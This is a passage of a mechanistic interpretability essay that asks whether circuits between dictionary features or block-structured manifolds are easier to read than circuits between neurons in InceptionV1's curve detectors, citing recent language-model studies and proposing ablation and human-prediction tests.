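The limit set by the number of channels also applies to convolutions, and InceptionV1's bottlenecks can make it tighter. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b receives mixed3a's output through only 32 channels. If all 2,048 features passed through them at equal strength, the typical overlap would be at least 0.17, about three times the minimum for the full 256 channels. The branch may pass on only the features it uses, and the ReLU after the bottleneck may remove some interference. Still, we should be especially careful with this branch because the curve detectors are concentrated there.

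Each position in the kernel adds another weight to check, so a pair of features has 25 in a 5×5 convolution. Interference at these positions doesn't look like random noise. Let $w^*_{ij}[\delta]$ be the ideal kernel from feature i to feature j. If we ignore overlap between the downstream features, the virtual kernel from feature k is

$$V_{kj}[\delta] = \sum_i (d_i\cdot d_k)\; w^*_{ij}[\delta]$$

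The overlap $d_i\cdot d_k$ is the same at every offset, so if k overlaps mainly with one real input, its kernel is a scaled-down copy of that input's kernel. For example, if a real curve feature's kernel has an arc of positive weights, an unrelated feature with an overlap of 0.3 will have the same arc at 30% of the strength. With an overlap of −0.3, the arc is negative and would look like the inhibition between opposite curve detectors that cancels echoes in the neuron circuit. A tidy spatial pattern is therefore weaker evidence for a feature circuit than it was for the neuron circuit.

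One check is to measure how much of a kernel can be reproduced from the kernels of overlapping features. But even a close reproduction doesn't prove that the connection is useless, because overlap can also help. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that the overlap strengthens the signal. For example, fur and dog ears often appear in the same photographs, so a dog-head feature might get a useful signal from fur simply because the fur direction overlaps with the ear direction.

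We don't know whether the measured proportions carry over to InceptionV1. The 70% of weights that Turner and colleagues could remove with little effect on performance were in a small one-layer language model, which processes text instead of images and has no convolutions.

### A loss test for InceptionV1

Nobody seems to have measured the helpfulness of virtual weights in a convolutional network. We could measure it for a sample of the virtual weights between mixed3a and mixed3b, using dictionaries that cover all of both layers.

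A virtual weight isn't stored in the network, so we can't simply set it to zero. We can instead remove its effect on a single downstream feature. For upstream feature i, downstream feature j and offset δ, we would recompute mixed3b at position p as if feature i were absent at p + δ. The dictionary then gives a new activation $f'_j(p)$ for feature j. We leave everything else in mixed3b unchanged, including the reconstruction error, and add

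$$\big(f'_j(p)-f_j(p)\big)\,d_j$$

to the real activation vector. After doing this at every position, we run the seven remaining modules and the classifier, and record the change in the loss. The average over many images is the connection's helpfulness. The recomputation uses the real bottlenecks, pooling and ReLUs, so it measures what the connection does in the network rather than what the linear formula predicts.

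Images in which feature i is inactive can't change the result, so we can skip them and count them as zero. Testing 1,000 weights on 10,000 images each would take 10 million partial runs, or about eight passes through the ImageNet training set. The sample should include weights of every size, with extra large ones. We could then compare how often large and small weights are helpful.

Most individual weights will have effects on the loss that are too small to detect. A classifier that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9 nats. Even if all of InceptionV1's improvement over guessing came from the 197 million virtual weights between these two layers, the average weight would contribute less than 0.00000004 nats. Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of the weights in their sample, because a typical weight helps in some places and hurts in others.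 Failing to detect an effect therefore wouldn't show that a weight is interference.

Removing whole kernels, or groups of several hundred weights of similar size, would be more practical and would also reveal connections that can replace each other. For example, if two inhibitory inputs are each strong enough to cancel an echo, removing either one alone would leave the loss unchanged, so both would look like interference. Removing them together would bring the echo back.

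## Are circuits between features easier to read than circuits between neurons?

When each layer's dictionary has eight times as many features as the layer has neurons, there are 64 times as many connections between features as between neurons. The features have to be easier to understand than neurons to make up for the extra connections. Nobody seems to have tested this trade-off in a convolutional network. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where several groups returned to neurons in 2026 after the field had worked mainly with learned features for years.

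### What makes a circuit easy to read

The most obvious requirement for a readable circuit is that its nodes have clear names. We can test a name by asking someone to use it to predict which images will activate the node.

Interpretable features don't guarantee a small circuit. Suppose two connected neurons have five meanings each, and we can't interpret the single kernel between them. A perfect dictionary would replace the neurons with ten features and up to 25 kernels. If six of those connections are real, we get six interpretable kernels in place of the original one. Someone who only wants to know about cars may need just one of them, but someone who wants to explain everything the two neurons do has to read all six. A fair comparison of size also requires both circuits to account for the same share of the network's behaviour.

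A circuit should also help us predict what will happen if we change the network, but people may be able to do this from the feature names alone. For example, most people who are told that a wheel feature connects to a car feature will guess that cutting the connection weakens the response to cars. To find out whether the weights are readable, we need to compare the predictions of people who have seen only the names with those of people who have also seen the weights.

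Circuits also differ in how consistent they are across images. If the most important inputs to a curve detector change with every photograph, we need a new diagram each time, however clear each one is. A circuit for curves should also be specific to curves, so that removing it barely impairs the network's ability to detect other things, such as textures.

### The case for features

A neuron has the same outgoing kernels regardless of what made it fire. Gorton's dictionary seems to derive both a boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature from neuron 376, and these can have different outgoing kernels because they combine neuron 376 with other neurons in different proportions.

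In language models, the evidence that features make clearer nodes than neurons once looked overwhelming. A human rater who didn't know which were which scored the features in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model far above its neurons. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In Dunefsky and colleagues' test on completing years, a handful of transcoder features also did better than the same number of neurons.

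### The case for neurons

Neurons are part of the network, so a neuron circuit has no reconstruction error and doesn't change when someone retrains a dictionary. Each neuron also has one ReLU, while a feature can depend on many.

The nonlinearity may also be one reason neurons are meaningful. Because it acts on each neuron separately, training has an incentive to put quantities that need their own threshold on their own neurons. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had used the outputs of an MLP's second weight matrix as the "neurons", but no nonlinearity acts on those outputs individually. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just after the nonlinearity in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this training incentive explains the difference. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to every channel, so the neurons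 in its published circuits were already suitable for such a comparison.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry information for many layers. Linsefors doesn't expect it among the MLP neurons, because interference there would add too much noise, and correcting it would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, we should use dictionaries for the residual stream and read the MLP neurons directly.

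InceptionV1 has no residual stream. The nearest equivalent is probably its narrow bottlenecks, such as the 32 channels that carry all of mixed3a's output to the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. The comparison is loose because these bottlenecks have ReLUs, unlike a residual stream. Still, it suggests using neurons to read the wide layers and a dictionary to read the bottlenecks.

### Two hundred neurons and 100,000 edges

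Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features on the verb-agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used for feature circuits. They ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. In each test, they set every node outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also set only the nodes inside the circuit to their average activations, to check that little of the preference remained.

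About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. SAE circuits of the same size did no better, even though they could include error nodes.

This result depends on the method for ranking nodes. With the averaged gradients that Marks and colleagues had used, circuits of features still needed somewhat fewer nodes than circuits of neurons. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinearity with a linear function that gives the same output on the current input, and needs only one gradient computation instead of ten. RelP improved the results a lot for neurons, slightly for features of MLP outputs, and not at all for features of the residual stream. So earlier work may have underrated neurons because its ranking methods were bad at finding the important ones. A ranking method designed for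 features might give them an advantage again.

The connections between the neurons are much less tidy. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. Ranking the edges one at a time may account for some of that number. Two hundred nodes have at most 19,900 pairs, so keeping all the connections among the best 200 neurons should give a smaller circuit. But 19,900 edges are still too many to read, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

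Arora and colleagues got their most readable circuit by grouping neurons. To find the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Tracing this question gave 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant, which changed the model's answer in the expected way for five groups and didn't change it for the sixth. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

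The prediction test therefore went well, but it covered 23 neurons that the researchers had selected because they made sense. The nodes of the final diagram are also combinations of neurons, like dictionary features, but people chose these combinations after looking at what the neurons do in one task, while an SAE learns them from activations in general.

### How clear are single neurons?

If most neurons have one clear meaning, features lose their main advantage over neurons. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a large language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job when we count positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations we include and what we count as one job.

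Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated meanings have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic. We could correctly describe it as a single unit, but we would have to watch it develop during training to find that description. The description would also be longer than "detects curves that bulge upwards", so a neuron with one function isn't necessarily a convenient node.

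*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions more directly on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents studied each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only this description, a second model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles the text that a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the second model estimated the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers then switched the neuron off and inserted these estimates in its place, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. They did this only for strong activations, which account for most of a neuron's influence.

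That last restriction matters for reading weights. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model's expert layers to zero on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. A description of a neuron's strong activations can therefore cover most of what it does for the model. But the echoes in the curve circuit are weak activations, and the inhibitory arcs in the kernels make sense only if we know about the echoes.

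inneratom-ai used the same 2.9% limit in the study that found larger models needing more neurons on each token, which covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's output instead of by what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by these unrelated inputs, even though it adds the same name each time, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't include "John". Their finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts therefore applies to what it adds on a single occasion, and the same neuron can still fire for unrelated reasons.

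Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so the circuit was still large, but those neurons were easy to interpret because they generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

In InceptionV1, a neuron affects the next layer through its kernels. We could apply the same idea by asking whether neuron 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cats and cars, has one consistent effect on later layers. But the language-model result gives us little reason to expect a particular answer, because the architectures differ. Llama adds every neuron's output to a shared residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap found that these outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, whereas InceptionV1 computes a new set of channels in every module.

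The most relevant evidence for convolutional networks is Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, which Cammarata trained over a 300-fold range of sizes and found broadly legible at every size. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car. If a lack of neurons forced the network to combine unrelated things, we would expect the smaller versions to be harder to read. The retrained InceptionV1 is the best place to look for readable neuron circuits in a deep convolutional layer.

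### One curve manifold

Neurons and features may both be the wrong units if what the network represents varies continuously, as the angle of a curve does. The ten curve neurons divide the circle of angles into ten overlapping ranges and an SAE divides it into more, but neither number necessarily has any significance for the network.

*Structuring Sparsity* uses a dictionary of blocks, each of which is a small group of b directions. It rebuilds an activation vector as

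$$x \approx \sum_{g\in S} D_g\,z_g$$

where S is the set of active blocks, the columns of $D_g$ are the block's directions, and $z_g$ is a list of b coordinates. The dictionary keeps the blocks whose lists have the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. Within an active block, all the coordinates can take any value, positive or negative. The length of $z_g$ tells us how strongly the concept is present, and its direction tells us which version of the concept it is. An ordinary SAE feature gives only the first of these.

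The block that covers curves of every orientation in InceptionV1 had 16 directions, far more than are needed to represent a circle. The researchers measured how its contribution changed as an artificial curve turned through 360 degrees. They split this change into harmonics, where the first completes one cycle per full turn, the second completes two, and so on. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, 89% in total. The second harmonic is the same when a curve is rotated by 180 degrees, and the researchers use this to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees.

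The paper concludes that the separate detectors are fragments of one manifold, a continuous surface or loop in activation space. This is a natural description of the activations, but it doesn't rule out the older one, in which the detectors are distinct features. Suppose a layer has ten neurons with identical, smooth tuning curves centered at evenly spaced angles. As a curve in the image rotates, their combined activity traces a closed loop, which can also be split into harmonics. The share of each harmonic depends only on the shape of the tuning curve. Ten distinct detectors would therefore also look like a manifold. To choose between the two descriptions, we need to know whether later layers use the angle as a continuous quantity or depend on the individual detectors.

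More general evidence also supports blocks. On artificial data made by adding up known manifolds, a single block typically recovered 93 to 97% of a manifold's variance, against about 53% for a single SAE feature. This was expected, since the data matched the blocks' assumptions and one direction can't cover a circle. A fairer comparison used the number of bits needed to describe activations in DINOv3, a vision transformer. Blocks needed fewer bits than single directions, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest. Much of the saving comes from having fewer active items to list. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying which 30 of 3,000 directions are active takes about 239.

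A short description of activations can still have complicated connections, so we also need to look at the weights.

### Weights between blocks

The virtual weight between two blocks is a small matrix at each offset. If $D_g$ holds the directions of the upstream block and $E_h$ holds the encoder directions of the downstream block as columns, it is

$$V_{hg}[\delta] = E_h^{\top}\,W[\delta]\,D_g$$

Between two blocks with two coordinates each, a 5×5 kernel becomes a grid of 25 2×2 matrices. The individual numbers in these matrices have no fixed meaning, because we can rotate a block's axes without changing what the block represents. We should either read quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as each matrix's overall magnitude, or choose axes with a known meaning, such as the harmonics for the curve block.

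The table compares the number of kernel entries between two layers with a 5×5 window. The number of features, twenty, is only illustrative, since nobody has published a count of the curve features.

| Nodes at each end | Kernel entries |
|---|---|
| Ten neurons | 2,500 |
| Twenty features | 10,000 |
| One block, all 16 coordinates | 6,400 |
| One block, first three harmonics | 900 |
| One block, first harmonic only | 100 |

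Replacing ten neurons with one block saves nothing unless we can drop most of its coordinates. If we can, the rules of the curve circuit become much shorter. For the first harmonic, the rule that the kernel turns with the detectors becomes

$$V[R\delta] = R\,V[\delta]\,R^{\top}$$

where R is a rotation by 90 degrees. In a 5×5 window, quarter turns sort the 24 outer positions into six sets of four, so the centre and one matrix from each set determine all 25. We could check this prediction on InceptionV1 by comparing the four matrices in each set.

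Echo cancellation also becomes simpler when described in terms of harmonics. Ignoring position, ten detectors in each of two layers are connected by 100 weights. Suppose the weight between detectors i and j is $\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are their preferred angles. Detectors with the same angle then excite each other most, and opposite detectors inhibit each other. These weights multiply the first harmonic by 5 and remove all the others. An echo makes a detector respond more similarly to a curve and its opposite, which weakens the first harmonic and strengthens the second. The weights remove the echo by letting only the first harmonic through.

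The ReLU, however, mixes harmonics. Applied to a pure cosine, it produces a second harmonic with 18% as much variance as the first. This step is easy to read in the neuron description, because each detector has its own threshold, but no fixed matrix between blocks can represent it. The linear part of the curve circuit is therefore easier to read in blocks, and the nonlinear part in neurons. Nobody seems to have published weights between blocks in InceptionV1, so we don't know how closely the real kernels follow these simple rules.

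### Features in random networks

Before crediting a dictionary with finding clear nodes, we should check whether it would also find them in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each sampled feature and used the description to judge which words in new examples activated the feature.

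In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that words had no consistent representation. The scores fell to near chance. So the clear features in random networks must come mostly from regularities in the text, which random weights pass on.

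In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they mostly still responded to one or a few tokens. The gap in the scores was also wider in the smallest models. A high score shows that someone can describe a feature, but it doesn't show that the network learned it.

This is a serious problem for circuits, because a random network could also have sensible-looking connections. Suppose a random convolution maps the direction $d_i$ of a stripe feature to $W[0]\,d_i$ at the centre of its window. If stripes are common in the data, a dictionary on the next layer may learn a feature close to that new direction. The virtual weight between the two stripe features would then be large, even though the network only passed the stripes on. A link between two animal features could arise in the same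 way. The arcs in the curve circuit are better evidence, because random weights would be unlikely to arrange small curves along a larger one.

Heap and colleagues' result concerns transformers, and nobody seems to have repeated it for InceptionV1. Researchers could easily do so by shuffling the weights within each layer, training new dictionaries, and asking people to judge circuits from the original and shuffled networks without knowing which is which.

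### A comparison on the curve circuit

The step from mixed3a to mixed3b is a good place to compare neurons, features and blocks, because we already know what the neuron circuit does. Gorton's tests with artificial curves also covered both neurons and features. The dictionaries should cover both layers completely, and each should be trained several times from different random starts, because a circuit that appears in only one version would be hard to trust.

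The three circuits need a common target that doesn't favour any of them. A curve neuron would favour neurons, so a better target is a linear probe that estimates a curve's angle from the whole activation vector of mixed3b. The classification loss on ordinary photographs would serve as a second target.

The circuits we compare should have the same number of kernel entries, because those are what people have to read. With 2,500 entries, we could draw all the connections between two sets of ten neurons, two sets of ten features, or two blocks with ten coordinates each. Lower limits would show which unit gives the best short summary. At each size, we would first keep only the chosen connections, set the other inputs to their averages, and run the real ReLUs. In a second test, we would remove the chosen connections and keep the rest. We would run both tests twice for features and blocks, once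 with their reconstruction errors left in and once with the errors set to their averages.

Repeating the selection on separate sets of photographs would show whether the same connections rank highest each time. Measuring the response to textures after removing each circuit would show whether the circuit is specific to curves.

For the human test, everyone should predict the effects of the same changes to the network. Deleting a neuron would be easiest to predict from the neuron diagram, and deleting a feature from the feature diagram. Spatial changes to the kernels avoid this bias. For example, we could set the outer ring of every 5×5 kernel in mixed3b to zero, or rotate every kernel by 90 degrees. Each person would see one of the three circuits, without being told which kind, and predict which curves the probe would get wrong after the change. Half of them would see the nodes without the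 kernels, and the difference in accuracy between the two halves would measure how much the weights helped.

Circuits between neurons may well be easier to read in this comparison, because the curve detectors are among the cleanest neurons in the network. A dictionary can even make this part of the layer harder to read, as the double-curve feature from neuron 359 shows. Features can help more where neurons are polysemantic, so we would need to run the same test around neurons such as 55 in mixed4e, with images of cats and cars instead of curves.
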